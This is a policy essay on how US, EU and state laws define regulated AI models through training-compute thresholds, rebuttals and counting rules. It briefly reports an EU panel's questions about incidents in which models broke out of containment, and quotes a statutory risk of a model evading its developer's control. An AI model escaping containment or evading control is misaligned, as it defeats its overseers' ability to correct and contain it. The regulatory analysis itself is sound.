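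The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, and it set no score that a model had to reach. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that it also did not require security measures or red-teaming. A company that had run no tests could have reported exactly that. The paper argues that the reporting duty still pushed companies toward testing, since few would want to look irresponsible to a regulator. This prediction about incentives is reasonable, but it is not evidence of what companies did.

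The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president can demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the reports, later explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the Act was relevant because military suppliers would need access to advanced models, those models would have to be reliable and secure against cyberattack, and the country had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. Only the last concern closely matches the dangers in section 3(k). The others would apply equally to a very useful model that posed no special risk.

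### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a one-time mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September 2024, it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports.

| | Interim tests in Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
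|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations, including runs planned within six months |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second, in a single datacenter | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-datacenter condition |

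The phrase "without sparsity" excluded the higher speed that chipmakers sometimes advertise, which assumes a chip can skip certain multiplications by zero. BIS would have dropped the single-datacenter condition, so a company would have had to count two buildings together if it had linked them with a fast enough network. But the higher network-speed threshold would have exempted owners of clusters with slower connections.

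BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third would count as two operations, as it does in the formula C = 6ND. Without this instruction, two companies could have reported totals that differed by a factor of two for the same training run.

The proposal also created uncertainty by counting the operations in a "training run", whereas the order counted those used to train a model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning some months later. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold. Under the proposal, the result would depend on whether the two stages were one run. BIS defined training to include both pretraining and fine-tuning, but did not specify whether to add them together.

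The proposal repeated the definition in section 3(k) almost word for word but gave it a smaller role. A company would have to notify BIS of any run or cluster above the thresholds, whether or not it had a model that met the definition. BIS would then send questions about the company's dual-use foundation models, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that new respondents would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It also acknowledged that the order's minimum threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar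 (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

### A narrower meaning of "foundation model"

NTIA adopted the order's definition for its 2024 report but shortened "dual-use foundation model" to "foundation model". In the report, an "open foundation model" is one whose weights are publicly available. NTIA acknowledged that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without a minimum number of parameters, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

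The shorthand makes the report easier to read, but it can also lead people to misquote it. BERT is a foundation model in the Stanford paper but is far too small to be one in NTIA's report. Someone who quotes NTIA on the risks of "open foundation models" may therefore seem to be describing thousands of small, harmless models that NTIA's definition excludes.

### Revocation and the fate of the proposed rule

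President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 actions, most of them unrelated to AI. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, or propose doing so.

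The president's letter to Congress of 17 March, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms that Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110. Some later accounts, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, an understandable mistake because that order's opening section says it revokes certain AI policies.

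The Commerce Department had not adopted the reporting rule by 20 July 2026. BIS had proposed to add it to Part 702 of the department's regulations as section 702.7, but on that date Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of those regulations. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal. Companies never had to file the quarterly reports, because a proposed rule imposes no duties.

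*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the order with showing that compute-based reporting is administratively workable, but concedes that nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the requirement. Even the evidence that such reporting is workable is thin. BIS collected information through its January 2024 survey but treated the answers as confidential, and the regular reporting system, which would have been a better test, never started.

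The 10^26 figure outlasted the order. In January 2025, BIS used it in an export-control rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the 2023 order, the rule required a licence to export the weights, which BIS would normally refuse. The Commerce Department later chose not to enforce the rule, although the law firm Pillsbury advises exporters that it has not been repealed. State legislatures also adopted 10^26 in their definitions of "frontier model", whereas Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a test of cyber capability.

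## The EU AI Act and the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, while Executive Order 14110 was still in effect in the United States. Its compute threshold for the most capable models is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Unlike the order, the Act gives developers a procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold does not belong in the regulated group.

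The Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. The "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model" mainly has to document it. If the model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the provider must also look for serious dangers and reduce them. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. It can be based anywhere in the world.

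### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021, with rules that varied according to an AI system's risk. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Council's position of December 2022 covered "general purpose AI systems". The Parliament's position of June 2023 introduced duties for "foundation models", which it defined much as the Stanford group had. The compromise of December 2023 combined "general-purpose" from the Council's term with "model" from the Parliament's.

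Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. The definition includes models trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision but doesn't require such training, whereas the American order required broad training data. A model built by another method would still qualify in the EU if it were general enough.

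The definition applies however the provider releases the model, whether as a download or through a paid service. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But the Commission treats even an unreleased model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

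### The lower tier and the 10^23 test

A small company might not know whether its model meets the standard of "significant generality". The European Commission decided it could not list the tasks a general-purpose model must perform, because the possible uses vary too much. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, use an "indicative criterion" instead. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

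The Commission singled out language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output allows this to the same degree. It included image and video generators because they can produce a wide range of content on request, although their uses are usually narrower than those of language models.

The number comes indirectly from Recital 98, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as general. The Commission estimated that eight unnamed models of roughly that size used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP of compute. A single compute figure was easier to apply than separate minimums for parameters and data, since compute rises with both.

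The compute test sometimes gives a different result from the recital it came from. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its compute under the formula C = 6ND is 7.5 × 10^22, below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital mentions, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its compute is 1.3 × 10^23, above the threshold.

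The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to the comparison of the consultation draft and final text in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after concluding that the smaller models among its original examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them only for research. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the higher threshold when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might have.

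The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets it, because transcripts are text, but is not general-purpose because it can do only one kind of task. Under the guidelines, models that only sharpen images or write music are not general-purpose either. A weather model fails the criterion at any size, since it produces neither language nor images or video from text. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose in the exceptional case that it performs a wide range of tasks well.

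Providers in the lower tier must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its parameters and the required information about it, is exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier.

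### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to these. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, which the upper tier is meant to address. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model and sell the results. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This covers far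 more than the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in the American definition.

Although the purpose is to control risk, the test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones. A provider whose model is as capable as the leading models on the market comes under the upper tier, and no one has to identify a particular danger. The wording closely resembles that of the UK paper for the Bletchley summit and raises the same difficulty, because "the most advanced" models keep changing. The European Commission accepts this, and expects the level of capability that qualifies to change over time as capabilities increase and risks evolve.

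Article 51(2) makes this moving standard usable with a numerical threshold. A general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. An earlier version of the provision, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a*, already contained this figure. The 10^25 threshold is in the legislation itself, whereas 10^23 appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

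This is a rebuttable presumption. A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations could also have high-impact capabilities, but the Commission would need other evidence of them.

### Notice, rebuttal and decision

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in the EU. Under Article 52(1), it must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the company learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run begins, because they reserve computing capacity well in advance. The two weeks would therefore normally start before that run. If the company had estimated less than 10^25 FLOP, it would have had to keep monitoring its compute use during training and for as long as it continued developing the model.

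In its notice, the company must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the estimate. Article 52(2) allows the company to include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks.

The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The company could support this with benchmark results or, if training has not finished, with forecasts based on smaller versions. The Commission also strongly advises companies to submit information about anything else that affects capability, such as the model's design, number of parameters, training data and the tools it will use. The company carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission takes into account how far the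 compute exceeds 10^25, so a company has a better chance with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than with one at 10^26.

A company might also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it is safe. The Commission does not accept this argument when it rests on measures the company has taken or plans to take to reduce the risks. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the company must keep managing. Safeguards can help the company meet its duties but cannot remove the model from the tier. Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 treated safeguards in much the same way.

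If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the company a draft of the decision and lets it see the file and respond. The final decision must give reasons. Submitting a rebuttal does not suspend the company's duties in the meantime.

| Event | Effect on the upper-tier duties |
|---|---|
| The model meets the 10^25 threshold | The duties begin |
| The Commission rejects the rebuttal | The duties continue, counted from the date the model met the threshold |
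| The Commission accepts the rebuttal | The duties end when the provider learns of the decision |
| The Commission designates a model as equivalent | The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision |
| The Commission designates a model whose provider failed to notify it | The duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider may also face a fine |

Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example because further training has made the model much more capable, or if the original information turns out to be incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model separately.

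For a model that stays in the upper tier, Article 55 adds four main duties to those of the lower tier. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission accepts compliance with a voluntary code of practice as one way to meet these duties. A provider that has not signed the code must show that its own methods are adequate.

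### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can place a model in the upper tier even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcing the Act. In either case it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
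- the training compute, or related measures such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, including specialized ones such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
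- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria measure popularity, which none of the American tests described so far takes into account. A model with modest capabilities, built into thousands of companies' products, could spread a fault widely even if it could not help anybody build a weapon. However, the annex does not give the criteria weights or passing scores, so a provider whose model is below the compute threshold cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate it. This removes some of the predictability that makes the compute test attractive.

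A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation of this kind once six months have passed. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

The guidelines describe no equivalent request for a model that entered the tier through the 10^25 presumption. Its provider can send a rebuttal with the original notice, and the Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. A model that matched the leaders in 2025 but had fallen far behind by 2027 would no longer seem to have high-impact capabilities, since these are defined relative to the most advanced models. It is unclear, however, how the provider would get the Commission to recognize this. The gap protects the public by keeping a provider from losing its safety duties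 merely because a competitor released a better model, but it fits poorly with a definition based on rank.

### What counts toward 10^25

The US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule left open whether pretraining and later reinforcement learning formed a single training run. The EU rules mostly settle this point. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, which builds its general abilities, and includes all the provider's later development of the model, before and after release. If a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

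Under Recital 111, cumulative compute includes the compute used for activities and methods intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces). The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10.

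A developer that merges the parameters of two models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, also counts the compute used to train the original models toward the total. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would thus produce a model above the threshold, although the merging itself takes little compute.

The developer can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
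- evaluations, red-teaming and other diagnostic work that does not improve the model
- failed experiments and exploratory research that improved the model only through what people learned
- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

Excluding the teacher's training matters most. For example, a developer might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, then use it to write 2 trillion private tokens. By the 2N estimate for generated tokens, writing them would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, would take another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total would be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, even if it had gained much of the teacher's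 ability. The Commission could still designate the student or show that it has high-impact capabilities, but the presumption would not apply.

For models in the lower tier, those without systemic risk, "training compute" in the guidelines means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Compute used to generate private synthetic data would therefore count toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 threshold.

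Providers can calculate the total in either of two ways. The architecture-based method counts the operations the model performs, and for some dense language models it reduces to C = 6ND. The hardware-based method uses

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips actually achieve. (N here has nothing to do with the number of parameters.) A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent of it, would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

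An estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, provided that the developer uses its best judgment and records its assumptions. This tolerance is sensible for a figure calculated before training, but it means that a model may have crossed the threshold if its estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A careful developer that estimates 8 × 10^24, for example, may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### When another company modifies the model

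The lifecycle rule covers work by the original provider or on its behalf. If a different company modifies the model, the European Commission has to decide whether that company has become the provider of a new model. The Act does not specify how to decide this. The Commission considers the company a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as an indicator, and the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the compute used for the original model.

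The modifier would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP if the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for a smaller model trained with 3 × 10^23. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have treated the same change differently depending on the model's size.

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace it with the relevant legal threshold. The cutoff for the modification's compute is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model is classed as having systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

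The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. Suppose the original developer used 6 × 10^26 FLOP and kept the figure secret. A modifier that knew the figure could use up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider, while one that neither knew it nor could estimate it would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixtieth of that amount. Whether the modifier had the legal duty could therefore depend on the original developer's secrecy.

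A new provider's duties depend on the tier. In the lower tier, they cover only the modification, so the provider documents the changes and the new training data, not the whole model. If it has modified a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the result also has high-impact capabilities. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on all the upper-tier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

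The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would use one third of the original model's training compute, and described the rule as primarily forward-looking. The rule exempts the great majority of companies that fine-tune models, but it also misses small changes with serious effects, such as removing a model's refusal training, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

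The one-third rule and the 10^25 threshold can also leave a model without a responsible provider. For example, one company might train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another might then modify it using 2.5 × 10^24 more, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The first company did not do the additional training, and the second used less than a third of the original compute. On a mechanical reading, neither has to notify the Commission, even though the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission could still find the modification significant, because one third is only an indicator and the Commission promises to assess each case individually.

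### The legal force of the guidelines

The Act itself sets the 10^25 presumption, the two-week deadline and the right to submit a rebuttal, so these are legally binding. The 10^23 criterion, the one-third rule and most of the counting rules are the Commission's interpretation, set out in guidelines that do not bind providers or courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. If the Commission fined a provider on the basis of the one-third rule, the provider could argue in court that the rule had no basis in the legislation.

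The guidelines still matter a great deal in practice, because only the Commission enforces this part of the Act and it has said it will base its enforcement on them. It can also amend or withdraw them without new legislation, and plans to review them when experience or changes in technology make this necessary.

There is no good evidence that the Commission had issued a revised version of its guidelines by late 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note of 30 July 2026, dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. But the note describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text, and the European Commission's web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, presents only one set. The July date is most likely a misprint for 18 July 2025, when the Commission published that text, while the April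 date remains unexplained.

### The dispute over the age of the threshold

EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in 2023, and developers have since used far more compute. In April 2026, Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) notes that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi calls the threshold outdated and describes the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

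The Act's standard of "high-impact capabilities" rises each time the leading models improve, but the presumption still starts at 10^25. A growing share of the models above that threshold will therefore not match the leaders. Their providers should have good grounds for a rebuttal, so the rebuttal procedure offers some protection against an outdated threshold. However, they still have to notify the Commission, assemble the evidence and carry out the upper-tier duties until they receive an answer. The Commission would also have to review dozens of weak models, leaving it less time for the strongest.

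Raising the threshold would reduce this work, but capable models could then fall below it if developers have learned to get more from the same amount of compute. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, without specifying whether it should rise or fall.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the legislation. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is slower than rewriting guidelines but much faster than amending the Act.

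The Commission has looked for alternatives to compute. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, set up a pool of experts to advise on how to categorize models in both tiers, and the Commission took their input into account in its 2025 guidelines. It still concluded that a criterion including compute was the most suitable one available for the lower tier, though it called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It left open using benchmarks later and promised to keep looking for criteria that smaller companies could apply easily.

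The Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This information is second-hand, from an internal note that MLex had seen, and the review may not change the threshold.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed rules for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online text of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 and does not mark the article as amended. The Commission does not appear to have announced a new threshold by late November.

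### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

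The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, as the lower tier requires. The other concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The Commission did not name the recipients of this second group, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

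In June 2026, the Commission appointed the members of the scientific panel, which can trigger a designation. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, by its 23 November meeting, the panel had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke out of containment. The panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Such questions do not themselves classify a model, and the answers could matter more for the Annex XIII criteria, which include a model's autonomy, than for the compute threshold, which the largest models have already passed.

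## "Frontier model" in California, New York, Illinois and Congress

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 at the end of August 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It used "frontier" in its title and in the name of a proposed oversight body, the Board of Frontier Models, but its duties applied to "covered models". The state laws that followed used "frontier model" as the defined term.

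### California's vetoed bill

Until 2027, SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the numbers of operations, while the dollar amounts stayed in the statute. The cost condition would have protected smaller companies if computing became cheap enough for them to afford 10^26 operations.

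Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he said the central question was whether to regulate systems by the cost and amount of computation or by their actual risks. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

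The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill did not restrict functions, and that once a model was found safe to release, the developer could offer it for any purpose. This is a good answer for the dangers the bill addressed, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can do so wherever it is used. The setting matters much more for harms such as biased hiring, which SB 1047 did not cover.

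Newsom's point about small models is harder to dismiss, since a compute threshold misses any models that have dangerous abilities below it. But he did not propose another test, and one based on "actual risks" would have the usual drawback that a developer could not know before training whether the law would cover a model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked for a law based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

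### The definitions in SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The law mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and it has no general ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom's signature suggests that his objection to regulating by size depended partly on how demanding the regulation was. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents.

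The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) builds its definitions in layers. A "foundation model" is an AI model that meets three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set
- its developer designed it for generality of output
- people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks

California defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition has no other criteria, whereas section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 included a minimum number of parameters and a danger test. It doesn't compare a model with others, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations will still be a frontier model in California after far better ones have replaced it, unless the legislature changes the number.

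The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Later training can therefore turn an existing model into a frontier model. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule had left unclear whether to add separate stages of training together. California has no equivalent of the European Commission's detailed counting rules, so a developer that uses a great deal of compute to generate private synthetic data has to decide for itself whether that work belongs to the "original training run".

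A "frontier developer" is a person, including a company, that has trained or started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Because intended use counts, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a planned training run, long before it has completed 10^26 operations.

This wording also matters for companies that modify other people's models. A bank might download an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^23. The result would still seem to be a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the bank used only a thousandth of the threshold amount, so on the more natural reading it is not a frontier developer. A regulator could argue that it is, since the definition of "frontier developer" refers back to a total that includes the original run. The EU's guidelines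 address this problem with the one-third rule, while California leaves it to interpretation.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A frontier developer with no sales of its own therefore counts as large if a company with billions in revenue controls it. The revenue does not have to come from AI.

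### Which duties apply to whom

Most of SB 53's safety-planning duties apply only to large frontier developers.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional rule for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | None | Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
| New or substantially modified models | Publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
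| Use inside the company | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
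| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Act's civil penalty, shown in the last row, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law but does not face that penalty. Employees of a smaller developer can still sue over retaliation.

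SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
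- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

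In Executive Order 14110, similar dangers helped define a dual-use foundation model. In SB 53, they determine what a developer must assess and disclose once its model has passed the compute threshold. A harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier model. However dangerous it is, a foundation model below that threshold cannot create a "catastrophic risk" as the term is used for transparency reports.

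The whistleblower provisions are broader because they use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model". If a safety engineer at a frontier developer finds that one of the company's smaller models can help someone build a weapon, the engineer can report it with legal protection, even though the model is below the threshold. An engineer at a company that has never trained a frontier model does not get this protection from SB 53.

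### The annual review

California's legislators expected their definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The statute sets a goal for each term. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is close to the researchers' meaning. In effect, officials use the researchers' meaning to judge whether the compute threshold applied to companies needs updating.

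The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider thresholds used in federal law and international standards. It should align with a federal definition to the extent consistent with the Act's purposes. It must also consider how easily a company can tell before training whether the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These three criteria favor a numerical threshold over a capability test, although outsiders could not easily check a compute figure if the developer kept its training records secret.

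The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the AI Act's threshold by delegated act.

### New York before and after the amendments

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally looked more like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the replacement text is in the Senate's amending bill (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

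| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation models |
| Size test | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications |
| Distilled models | Covered if made from a model that met the size test, at a compute cost above $5 million | No separate coverage |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
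| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

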